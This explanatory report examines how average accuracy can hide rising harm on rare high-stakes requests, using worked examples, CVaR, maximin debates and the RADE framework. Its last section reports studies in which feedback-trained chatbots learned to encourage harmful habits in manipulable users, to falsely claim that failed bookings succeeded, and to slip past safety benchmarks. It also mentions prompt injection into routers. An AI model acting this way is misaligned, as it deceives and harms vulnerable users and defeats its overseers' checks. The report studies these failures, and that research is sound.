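# How average performance metrics can hide growing risk in rare, high-stakes uses of AI

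## What a high-stakes slice is, and what "risk" means here

Companies that run AI assistants judge them largely by averages, such as the share of answers that are correct or the share that users mark with a thumbs-up. An average gives every request the same weight, however serious its consequences. If only a few requests in a thousand have serious consequences, a new version of the assistant can fail more often on those few and still raise the average by doing slightly better on the rest. The operator sees an improvement and releases the new version, even though it gives worse answers to the people whom errors could harm most.

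*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) gives the everyday example of an assistant that receives three requests one morning: to rewrite a meeting note, to find a supplier's current return policy, and to say whether an action on a customer's account should go ahead. If the assistant gets the note wrong, somebody fixes a sentence by hand. If it gets the account request wrong, an unauthorised action may go through. An accuracy score counts both errors equally.

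### Slices, stakes and expected harm

A *deployment metric* is a number that summarises how a system performs on its traffic, such as "the assistant answered 95% of this week's questions correctly". A *slice* is a defined subset of requests or users for which the operator measures performance separately, such as all questions in Portuguese or all questions about taking two medicines together. The *prevalence* of a slice is its share of all traffic. If 300 of every 100,000 questions are about combining medicines, that slice has a prevalence of 0.3%.

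A slice is high-stakes when a failure inside it does far more harm than a failure elsewhere. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an extreme hypothetical example. An expensive model answers every request correctly. A cheap one answers 99% correctly, and the 1% it gets wrong are all one type of question about drug interactions. An operator who asks for 99% of the expensive model's quality can send all traffic to the cheap model, meet the target exactly, and give a wrong answer to everyone in that slice. Any target for average quality has this weakness, because it limits the number of failures but not where they occur.

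Stakes also differ from difficulty. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines the consequence of a failure as the damage that follows if a system puts a wrong answer into use. For example, an error in documentation confuses a few users briefly, while a faulty database migration can corrupt live data and take weeks to repair. The paper compares consequence with difficulty on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports, and finds rank correlations between −0.11 and +0.05, depending on who or what assigned the consequence labels. Difficulty was therefore almost no help in predicting how much damage a failure would do. Medical or financial requests might behave differently, but the result is reason enough not to use difficulty as a stand-in for stakes.

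The *stakes weight* is the number of ordinary failures that one failure in a high-stakes slice counts as. With a weight of 50, one wrong answer about a combination of medicines is as bad as fifty clumsy meeting notes. He et al. use a much gentler scale, with weights of 0, 1 and 2 for low, medium and high consequence, and note that zero is a reference level and does not mean "harmless". *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses money instead, adding a fixed sum to the serving bill for every answer that falls below a quality standard and leaving the size of that sum to be set for each application. Traffic data cannot determine the weight, because it expresses a judgement about how bad an outcome is.

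*Expected harm* puts frequency and cost together. For each request, multiply the chance of failure by the cost of that failure, then add up the products:

H = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Suppose a meeting note has a 5% chance of an error that costs $2, and a bank transfer has a 0.1% chance of an error that costs $5,000. The expected harm is 10 cents for the note and $5 for the transfer, which is fifty times as much even though the transfer is fifty times less likely to go wrong.

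Abbas and colleagues use the same product in their cost formula. They require the cost to include damage to users and third parties, because an operator who counts only refunds and fines would assign no cost to harming people who have no legal claim. Some harms, such as a severe clinical error, have no defensible price, so for those they set a maximum probability instead of multiplying probability by cost.

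### Terms for running and testing a system

A *router* is a component that decides which model, or how much computing, each request receives. Operators use routers to save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model and the rest to a strong one, but this also affects the quality of answer each user gets. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) measured this routing in RouteLLM, which was trained on human preference data to choose between a weak and a strong model. At a 50% operating point, requests about harassment reached the strong model 32 percentage points less often than other requests of matched length, and requests about self-harm 24 points less often. Sexual and violent requests reached it more often, and a second router behaved differently on both, so there is no general rule that routers neglect sensitive topics. The weak model may still answer well, but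 the figures show that a router can treat slices very unequally without being designed to.

Developers often estimate how well a new version would perform before releasing it to users. *Offline reward* is the score that a new policy (a rule for choosing what to do in each situation) is estimated to earn on logged or simulated data. One example in *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with 296 recorded episodes in which an agent used software tools to complete 37 tasks. The paper builds a statistical model of the environment from the individual steps in those episodes. In that model, the policy that always picks the highest-valued action earns an average reward of 0.80. This estimate is based entirely on the recorded episodes, and the policy has not been tried with users.

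In a *shadow run*, the next stage, the new version runs on live requests, but users never see its output. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) reports a shadow run of a controller that recommends how much context, prompt detail and tool use an agent should have at each turn. The system logged every recommendation but acted on none. The run confirmed that the recommendations stayed within bounds, but it could not show how many tokens the controller would have saved or whether tasks would have gone better or worse.

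Getting that kind of evidence requires people to use the new version. A *canary* is a trial release to a small share of live traffic, for example one request in a hundred, while the old version serves the rest. The name comes from the caged birds that coal miners carried to detect gas, and users in the trial are similarly exposed to any errors the new version makes. Wang recommends a fixed order, starting with a shadow run, then a small canary, then a controlled comparison of the two versions, and only then wider release.

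One more term has no agreed name. A *compute floor* is a minimum of inference compute, model strength or tool access guaranteed to every request assigned to a slice. (Inference compute is the computing a model spends on producing an answer, as opposed to the computing spent on training it.) A rule that every question about medicines goes to the strongest available model would be one. Papers describe this device, or close relatives of it, in different words:

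- Wang writes of a "minimum necessary tool budget" for coding tasks, after replaying old sessions and finding that a cost-saving controller often left such tasks with too little access to tools.
- Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, reserves a quota of requests for one class of customer, so that a badly calibrated learned component cannot crowd them out. The quota protects admission and punctual service, and it follows the customer's contract, whatever the request is about.
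- Amazon's Bedrock service has a tier called "Reserved", which *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) lists beside Priority, Standard and Flex. These too are commercial service levels, with no reference to the stakes of a question.

"Floor" by itself is also ambiguous. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* it means a minimum quality of answer. Elbakoury and colleagues explain that a quality floor on a slice does not require the strongest model, because a cheaper model that does equally well there also meets it. An operator who wants the strongest model used on every request in the slice has to make that a routing rule.

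### Two meanings of "tail"

People who worry about averages often say that the danger lies "in the tail". They can mean either of two things.

In work on what language models know, "the tail" is a small subpopulation defined by its rarity, such as rare names, dialects or diseases. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word this way. It cites research by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on "hidden stratification", in which a model scores well overall but consistently fails on a small, clinically important subgroup. For instance, a medical-imaging model might keep missing a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer.

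In the study of risk, the tail is the worst end of a distribution of losses. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* and point out that even an expected cost can make the tail look harmless. If a disaster of cost C happens with probability ε and everything else costs about nothing, the expected cost is roughly ε × C. A one-in-100,000 chance of a cost of 10,000 therefore has an expected cost of only 0.1. Their own measure ignores all outcomes below a chosen percentile and averages the rest, giving larger losses more weight.

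Expected harm is still a much better measure than accuracy because it counts the full harm of each severe failure. But two systems with equal expected harm can do very different amounts of harm on their worst days, so it helps to separately track *tail risk*, the part of expected harm that comes from rare and severe failures.

A slice can be rare and low-stakes. Perhaps one request in 100,000 asks for a limerick in Esperanto, and the assistant fails at most of them. These requests are a tail only in the sense that they are rare, since a failure gives the user bad rhymes and does no further harm.

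Severe losses can also occur without a rare slice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) works out the arithmetic for a model that receives 1,000,000 queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, and if the queries are independent, about 63% of days will have at least one. No particular type of question accounts for these failures, and the same question asked again would almost certainly get a safe answer.

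Their experiments show how easily a quick check misses such a risk. They gave models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Because the requests asked for harmful content, these rates don't apply to a question about train times, but a small sample can miss any kind of rare output.

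A high-stakes slice is a small group of requests that someone can describe in advance and whose failures are among the most severe. Measuring slices separately can expose a problem in such a group, but it helps little with a severe failure that is equally likely on every request.

### Three neighbouring problems

The concept closest to a high-stakes slice is unequal performance between demographic groups, where slices are defined by who is asking and the concern is fairness, even when each failure is small. For example, an assistant that writes slightly stiffer birthday messages in one dialect treats its speakers worse without endangering anyone. A high-stakes slice is defined by how much harm a failure would do, and its users may come from every group. The two overlap when a group's requests are poorly served and a wrong answer could do serious harm. Elbakoury and colleagues describe how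 this can happen when a router is trained mostly on majority-language text. The router is more likely to misjudge how hard a minority-language request is, and the average still looks acceptable despite the resulting bad answers. If the request concerns a medicine, the unfair treatment is also dangerous. Abbas and colleagues accordingly want every limit on severe failures to hold within each affected group as well as across all users.

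A change in the incoming data is a separate problem from a worsening slice. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (2025), a classification for finance, lists drift away from the data used to calibrate a metric separately from bias against demographic or business segments. An average can hide a worsening slice without any drift, because the system can change while its users keep asking the same things. The two problems overlap when a slice's prevalence changes. If a flu outbreak doubles the number of medical questions, expected harm rises even though the assistant is as reliable as before. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026), which concerns groups of models that grade other models' answers, tests this sort of change by fitting a plan on one mix of slices and applying it to another. The plans stayed useful where the original sample held enough examples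 from the slice in question, a condition that rare slices are the least likely to meet.

Finally, a deliberate attack requires an adversary, whereas a cheaper model can get worse at questions about medicines without anyone intending it. Yet an attacker can exploit the same weakness. Elbakoury and colleagues list prompt injection into routing signals among the practical risks of routers. Prompt injection means planting text that a system wrongly treats as an instruction. An attacker who makes a dangerous request look routine could steer it towards the weakest model. Abbas and colleagues ask for tests on adversarial, shifted and high-severity slices, and name the three separately so that good results on one cannot stand in for another.

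### The running example

In this hypothetical case, an assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a day. Of these, 5,000 (0.5%) are high-stakes, such as questions about doses of medicine or instructions to move money. The other 995,000 are ordinary. The operator is running an old version of the assistant and has a new version ready to replace it.

| Slice | Requests a day | Old version fails on | New version fails on |
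|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 995,000 | 5% | 4% |
| High-stakes | 5,000 | 2% | 4% |

The mix of requests is the same for every version. The failure rates are the true ones and every request is labeled correctly, although a real operator would have to estimate the rates and guess many of the labels. The stakes weight is unspecified.

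## How an average can improve while expected harm rises

Whether a better average hides greater harm depends on how much worse a high-stakes failure is than an ordinary one. A short calculation gives the threshold.

### The break-even weight

Let p be the prevalence of the high-stakes slice, which makes 1 − p the share of ordinary requests. Suppose a new version lowers the ordinary failure rate by d and raises the high-stakes failure rate by r. Per request received, it removes (1 − p)d ordinary failures and adds pr high-stakes ones. The average failure rate counts all of them alike, so it improves when

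(1 − p)d > pr

With a stakes weight of w, expected harm rises when w × pr is larger than (1 − p)d, or in other words when

w > (1 − p)d ÷ (pr)

The right-hand side is the break-even weight. If the high-stakes slice gets worse at all, this weight is finite, and expected harm rises when the stakes weight exceeds it. We therefore can't conclude from a better average alone that harm has fallen.

In the example, p is 0.005, d is 0.01 and r is 0.02. Ordinary failures fall from 49,750 to 39,800 a day, while high-stakes failures double from 100 to 200. The average failure rate drops from 4.985% to 4.0%. The new version removes 9,950 ordinary failures and adds 100 high-stakes ones, so the break-even weight is 99.5. If a high-stakes failure counts as 50 ordinary ones, daily harm, measured in ordinary failures, falls from 54,750 to 49,800. If it counts as 1,000, daily harm rises 60%, from 149,750 to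 239,800.

The average would barely change even if the new version got all 5,000 high-stakes requests wrong. It would then fail 44,800 times a day, or on 4.48% of requests, which is still a better average than the old version's.

When high-stakes requests are rarer, they are easier to overlook and their failure rate is harder to estimate precisely. But their failures also have to be worse before they outweigh gains elsewhere. With 500 high-stakes requests a day instead of 5,000 and the same changes in failure rates, the break-even weight would be 999.5, so the release would be almost neutral at a weight of 1,000.

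### When only the traffic changes

A change in traffic, such as one caused by a flu outbreak, can raise expected harm while the average improves, even if the assistant itself doesn't change. Suppose the old version stays in service, failing on 5% of ordinary requests and 2% of high-stakes ones, and a hospital starts recommending the assistant to patients. High-stakes requests grow from 0.5% to 1% of the daily million. High-stakes failures double to 200, while ordinary failures fall slightly to 49,500 as ordinary requests decline. The average failure rate improves to 4.97% because the assistant is more reliable on the growing share of high-stakes requests. With each high-stakes failure weighted 1,000 times as heavily as an ordinary one, daily harm rises from 149,750 to 249,500.

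A much smaller weight is enough to produce this result. If a is the ordinary failure rate and h is the high-stakes one, replacing an ordinary request with a high-stakes one removes a chance a of an ordinary failure and adds a chance h of a severe one. Expected harm therefore rises whenever the weight w is greater than a ÷ h, which here is 2.5.

Real improvements may not make up for such a shift. Suppose that in the same period the operator releases a version that fails on 4.5% of ordinary requests and 1.5% of high-stakes ones. Both failure rates have fallen and the average is down to 4.47%, yet daily harm is 194,550, about 30% more than before the hospital's recommendation. Withdrawing the release would still be a mistake, because the old version would cause 249,500 in daily harm on the new traffic. The operator has to compare both versions on the same mix of requests to judge the release,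 and count the harm on the traffic that actually arrived to judge whether users are safer than last month.

These cases resemble Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) illustrates it with two groups, each split into two subgroups. The first group succeeds in 4 of 20 cases in one subgroup and 36 of 60 in the other, while the second group succeeds in 18 of 60 and 14 of 20. The second group has the higher success rate in both subgroups (30% against 20%, and 70% against 60%) but the lower rate overall (40% against 50%), because most of its cases fall in the subgroup where success is less common. A well-known set of university admissions figures shows the same pattern. Women's overall admission rate was 30.35% and men's was 44.52%, and *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) traces the gap mainly to differences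 in which of six departments men and women applied to.

In the running example, one slice improves while the other gets worse, and the mix of requests is fixed, so it is not a case of Simpson's paradox. With a fixed mix, the average cannot improve if every slice gets worse, because each slice's weight in the average stays the same. Such a reversal requires the mix to change. If high-stakes requests grew to 10% of the total while failure rates rose to 2.5% for those requests and 5.1% for the rest, the average failure rate would still improve, to 4.84%.

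The hospital case matches a relative of Simpson's paradox. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls it Yule's association paradox, in which two things are unrelated in every subgroup but related in the total. Here the overall failure rate differs between the two months, though the rate within each slice stays the same.

Some authors use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to reduce one kind of bias makes other kinds worse. The pooled results showed no such side effect, but separating the questions by context showed that bias concerning physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability had become significantly worse in ambiguous contexts. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but a loss in some contexts that disappears in the pooled figure is closer to the running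 example than to a full reversal. The difference matters because an operator who looked only for full reversals would find nothing wrong with the new version.

### Four replacements for the plain average

The table shows four alternatives applied to the running example, with a stakes weight of 1,000 where one is needed. Two appear twice because their results depend on whether a failure counts as 1 or as its stakes weight.

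| Measure | Formula | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1 − p)a + ph | 4.985% | 4.0% |
| Stakes-weighted average | (1 − p)a + wph | 0.150 | 0.240 |
| Worst slice, each failure counts as 1 | max(a, h) | 5% | 4% |
| Worst slice, with stakes weight | max(a, wh) | 20 | 40 |
| Conditional value at risk, each failure counts as 1 | mean of the worst 0.1% of losses | 1 | 1 |
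| Conditional value at risk, with stakes weight | mean of the worst 0.1% of losses | 100.9 | 200.8 |
| Hard limit of 2.5% on the high-stakes slice | h ≤ 2.5% | 2%, passes | 4%, fails |

The **stakes-weighted average** is the expected harm per request, and it rises by the same 60% as daily harm. To calculate it, total expected harm should be divided by the number of requests. Dividing by the total weight instead would give 2.5% for the old version and 4.0% for the new one, but that percentage can mislead when traffic changes. In the hospital case, it would fall from 2.5% to about 2.3% while harm rose by two thirds, because the extra high-stakes requests also increase the total weight.

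Weights can also be based on rarity instead of stakes. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) gives small subgroups more influence on a score and treats a gap between the weighted and unweighted scores as a warning that the unweighted one is too optimistic about those subgroups. In the running example, weighting the two slices equally would give a failure rate of 3.5% for the old version and 4% for the new, which reveals the problem. But equal weighting also involves a hidden judgement about stakes, since it counts one high-stakes failure as much as 199 ordinary ones simply because ordinary requests are 199 times as common.

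Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested an image classifier that had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% of the time on its worst group. The photographs usually showed waterbirds against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. To address such gaps, the researchers trained models to minimise the largest average loss in any of several predefined groups.

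In the running example, however, the unweighted failure rate on the worst slice falls from 5%, on the old version's ordinary slice, to 4%, the new version's rate on both slices. The failure rate on the high-stakes slice doubles from 2% to 4%, but it never exceeds the rate on the ordinary slice, so the measure doesn't reflect the increase unless losses are weighted by stakes.

**Conditional value at risk.** This measure, CVaR for short, comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, defined it as the average of the losses beyond a chosen percentile. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that losses vary smoothly, which right-or-wrong answers do not. Their later *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers losses that come in steps. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives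 a formula that works in either case:

CVaR = the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of t + E[(L − t)₊] ÷ α

L is the loss on a request, α is the share of worst cases to average over, E is the average over all requests, and (L − t)₊ is the amount by which L exceeds t, or zero otherwise. With α at 0.1% and a stakes weight of 1,000, the best threshold for the old version is t = 1. The loss on each of its 100 high-stakes failures exceeds t by 999, which averages 0.0999 over a million requests. Dividing by α (0.001) and adding t (1) gives 100.9.

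Sorting the day's losses gives the same figure. In the old version, the worst 0.1% of requests consists of 100 high-stakes failures that count 1,000 each and 900 ordinary failures that count 1 each, for an average loss of 100.9. In the new version, it consists of 200 high-stakes failures and 800 ordinary ones, for an average of 200.8. If every failure counted as 1, the average would be 1 for both versions, because each has far more than 1,000 failures a day.

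Widening the tail to the worst 5% of requests does not solve this, because the unweighted CVaR falls from 0.997 to 0.8 and so shows an improvement, just as the average does. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that CVaR moves exactly with the mean when imperfect results are rarer than the chosen tail share. The tail then contains every imperfect result, and perfect results fill the rest.

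Even with stakes weights, a tail average can fail to distinguish the two versions if the tail share is too small. The worst 0.01% is only 100 requests, and both versions have enough high-stakes failures to fill it, so both score 1,000. *SHARP* (2026) compares language models by their average risk over the worst 5% of prompts. It avoids the problem of identical losses by giving each prompt a graded risk score instead of a pass or fail.

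CVaR can also apply to the difference between two versions. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) does this for rules that decide which computing jobs a system admits to its graphics processors. Rules tuned for the best average did worse than first-come, first-served on 7.5% of job streams, and over the worst 5% of streams they were 9.2% worse on average. The paper therefore minimises the CVaR of the change in loss when both rules face the same stream. If that CVaR is negative, the new rule has a lower average loss even over its worst comparisons, and therefore a lower average loss overall.

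No new version of an assistant could pass this test if it compared single answers. The old version already answers about 95% of requests correctly, and on those the new one can only match it or do worse, so the worst differences never average below zero. The test becomes useful when it compares larger batches whose harm can go up or down, such as a day's high-stakes traffic.

A hard limit on failures in the high-stakes slice doesn't require weighting failures by their stakes, and it rules out any version that exceeds it, however much that version improves elsewhere. Whether the limit detects a rise in harm can depend on whether failures are measured against requests in the slice or against all requests. In the hospital case, the slice still fails at 2%, so a 2.5% limit on that rate would miss the change. A limit of 150 high-stakes failures per million total requests would detect it, because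 the count rises from 100 to 200.

### The objection to protecting the worst slice

Judging a system by its worst slice can mean giving up large benefits for many people to gain a small one for a few. Suppose one version fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 4% of high-stakes ones, and another fails on 3.8% and 3.9%. The second ranks higher under the unweighted worst-slice rule, but it would prevent only 5 high-stakes failures a day while causing 27,860 more ordinary ones.

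Economists and philosophers had this argument in the 1970s. The philosopher John Rawls held that people should judge a society's basic institutions by how they treat its worst-off members, a rule known as maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) objected that it gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however little that person gains and however much everyone else loses. He imagined a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, though it would do the other patient far more good.

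In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished his principle of fairness from the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty, and said the principle did not apply to small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi replied that scale makes no difference, since a country allocating scarce medical staff faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people. Harsanyi has the better argument on this point. Even if Rawls were right, his defence would give little support to a rule that judges software releases by their worst-performing slice, because he meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society.

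A better reply is to keep the priority but make it finite. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) describes a rule that multiplies the welfare of the worst-off group by a factor k greater than 1 before adding everyone else's, with maximin as the extreme case in which k is infinite. In the example above, accepting 27,860 ordinary failures to avoid 5 high-stakes ones makes sense only if the stakes weight is above 5,572. Stating the weight lets people defend or dispute it openly.

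The loss in average accuracy may also be small in practice. On a task of recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Training for the worst group, with a strong penalty against overfitting, lowered the average to 93.5% but raised accuracy on the worst group to 86.7%. The loss may be larger on other tasks, but the objection depends on a steep trade-off, and an operator can measure whether there is one.

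Maximin also ignores everything except the worst result. A version that failed on 4% of ordinary requests and only 1% of high-stakes ones would be clearly better than the new version in the running example, but maximin would score them equally. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) reports that 83% of the systems entered in a 2021 search-ranking competition tied when scored by their worst result. The usual fix, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst results, then the third-worst, and so on.

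The average for a slice can hide high-risk failures just as the overall average can. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a rule which protects the group with the lowest average overlooks very badly-off people in groups that do well on average. Similarly, a model could fail on 2% of all medical questions but on 20% of those about doses for infants.

Harsanyi himself thought maximin was an acceptable approximation in practical work such as setting income tax rates. It requires less detailed comparison between one person's gains and another's. Operators who cannot agree on a stakes weight are in a similar position and may reasonably watch the worst slice until they do.

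### Prices and limits

Weighting failures by their stakes gives each severe failure a finite weight, so enough ordinary improvements can always outweigh one more severe failure. Some people accept this for every kind of harm, while others want limits that hold no matter how large the benefits elsewhere.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) presents a method that subtracts a penalty for the chance of harm from the outcome. It counts a patient as harmed when a treatment leaves that patient worse off than the alternative would have. In the paper's invented example, four patients choose between surgery and medication at each of two stages. Surgery for everyone at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30 points, but harms half of the patients at each stage. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 points and halves the average harm rate to a quarter. Any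 penalty above half a point per harmed patient makes surgery followed by medication the better plan.

Supporters of weighting can argue that a limit also implies a weight. An operator who rejects the new version because of a 2.5% limit accepts 9,950 more ordinary failures a day to avoid 100 high-stakes ones, and so behaves as if the stakes weight were at least 99.5. A limit also doesn't distinguish between versions that meet it. A third version that fails on 4% of ordinary requests and 2.4% of high-stakes ones would pass, although it would cause 20 more high-stakes failures a day than the old version and, at a weight of 1,000, raise daily harm from 149,750 to 159,800. If the limit were 1%, neither the old version nor the third would meet it, and the operator could not use it to determine which one does less harm.

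Abbas and colleagues start their case for limits with harms that have no credible price, such as severe clinical errors, which they cap at a maximum probability. In their view, adding a severity score to a dollar amount would give a total with no meaningful unit. Even if a harm can be given a number, they limit it by default when it falls on people who never accepted the risk or when its price rests on assumption. They also warn that a system that maximises monetary value will tend to devote more capability to the requests customers pay most for. They accept this for speed or convenience but not for safety, so their limits on severe harm must also hold for low-value requests.

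Their framework, RADE (short for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency), combines the two approaches. It scores a system by its net value:

net value = U − λC

U is the expected value of correctly completed requests. C is the expected cost of computing, retries, human review and failures that have a price, and λ converts that cost into the units of U. The formula excludes failures without a price. Instead, each kind k of these failures has a maximum probability, pₖ ≤ εₖ, and net value counts only if the system meets all of these limits. Some priced failures can also have a limit.

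The framework subtracts costs instead of dividing by them, because a ratio favours systems that do very little but do it cheaply. In the paper's example, one system completes 20% of requests at a cost of 1 cent per request, another completes 90% at 10 cents per request, and each completed request is worth $1. The first system has a higher ratio of value to cost (20 versus 9), but the second produces more net value per request (80 cents versus 19 cents).

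In the running example, suppose RADE is applied with a price on ordinary failures and a limit of 150 high-stakes failures per million requests. It excludes the new version before comparing any benefits. It would admit the third version, with 120, and rank it above the old one if running costs were equal. Someone who prices every high-stakes failure at 1,000 ordinary ones would keep the old version instead. The mixed approach is therefore stricter than pricing when a version exceeds the limit and more lenient when it falls below. An operator could narrow the gap by using a rough price below the limit, even for harms that are hard to price exactly, though RADE deliberately leaves such harms out of the sum.

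Abbas and colleagues present RADE as a way of accounting and report no experiment showing that it makes deployments safer. They acknowledge that the limits, the prices and the line between the two remain value judgements. An operator gains from loose limits and low prices, since both make more releases look acceptable. Abbas and colleagues therefore want regulators, independent auditors or the communities at risk to help set them, and ask operators at least to publish the numbers with their reasons. In the running example, a limit of 2.5% on the high-stakes slice blocks the new version, while a limit of 5% allows it.

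## How training and selecting on reward can shift harm onto a few users

An operator can end up with a version like the new one in the running example without anyone intending it. Developers train assistants partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They then compare versions, often by estimated reward, and release the best. Either the training or the selection can shift failures onto a small group of users.

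### A reward that counts every interaction alike

Suppose each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0. Average reward then equals average accuracy, so training that could produce either version would favour the new one, despite its extra high-stakes failures.

Such trade-offs can arise because a model's style affects its answers to all requests. People asking about film times may prefer short, cheerful answers. If the model learns to write that way everywhere, it may leave out a warning or a clarifying question when someone asks about a drug dose.

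*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that researchers at Meta trained partly on the hearts users could leave on a message. Users left hearts on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers built a reward model to predict the chance that an answer would receive a heart. They trained three versions of the assistant with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts: 0 (the baseline), 0.1 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and their safety scores also fell.

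The 28% increase amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The third version gained some of them by ending conversations needlessly with phrases like "bye, sending love!", since people often leave hearts on farewells. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Fewer questions may suit someone who wants a meeting note, but an assistant asked about a child's dose may need to ask the child's weight. Han and colleagues give no separate results for medical requests, so any harm there is conjecture. They found that the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely leave a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

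The reward model also has little data to learn from in a rare slice. In the running example, a million messages a day would produce about 1,000 hearts. Only five would come from high-stakes requests, even if those users reacted as often as everyone else. In Meta's data, hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

### Users who reward harmful answers

Some users reward the failure itself. Someone looking for an excuse to start drinking again may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that supplies one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration that training on such feedback can teach a model to harm a small minority while treating everyone else well. They built four simulated settings:

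- In the therapy setting, users discuss a problem such as gambling or drug use and want the chatbot's approval to continue.
- In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool returns an error, which the user cannot see.
- In the advice setting, users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In the political setting, users ask questions that reveal their own opinions.

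A second language model played the user and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that initially showed almost no harmful behaviour because of its safety training. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use and theft, told users that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

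In those experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues called these users "gameable" and, for the therapy setting, added others whose feedback did not reward harm. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% suitable advice. It identified the gameable users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a test where half of the users were gameable, the chatbot learned the same behaviour even when the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue.

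Even a small minority of gameable users can make harmful answers raise the average rating if the chatbot can tell them apart from other users. Suppose a harmful answer raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If the chatbot has to answer everyone in the same way, the harmful answer raises the average only when more than half of users are gameable. If it can give the harmful answer to gameable users alone, the average rises by 3 points times their share of all users, which is a gain however small that share is. The chatbot doesn't have to identify gameable users perfectly. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

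The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed in standard safety-training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The filter often helped, though none of its four variants was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

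Standard benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy* (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) often missed the problem even when no remedy had been applied. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model. Model judges could recognise the more blatant harm, but only in conversations like those used for training, which outsiders do not have.

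No real person rated an answer in this study, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. In the advice setting, for example, simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated later answers more highly. The experiments therefore show that training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in commercial systems.

Evidence from real users suggests that people sometimes reward answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Yet in a separate set of conversations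 with user feedback, those flagged as moderate or severe risks received a thumbs-up more often than average. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and people who leave feedback may not be typical. In a further test, a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

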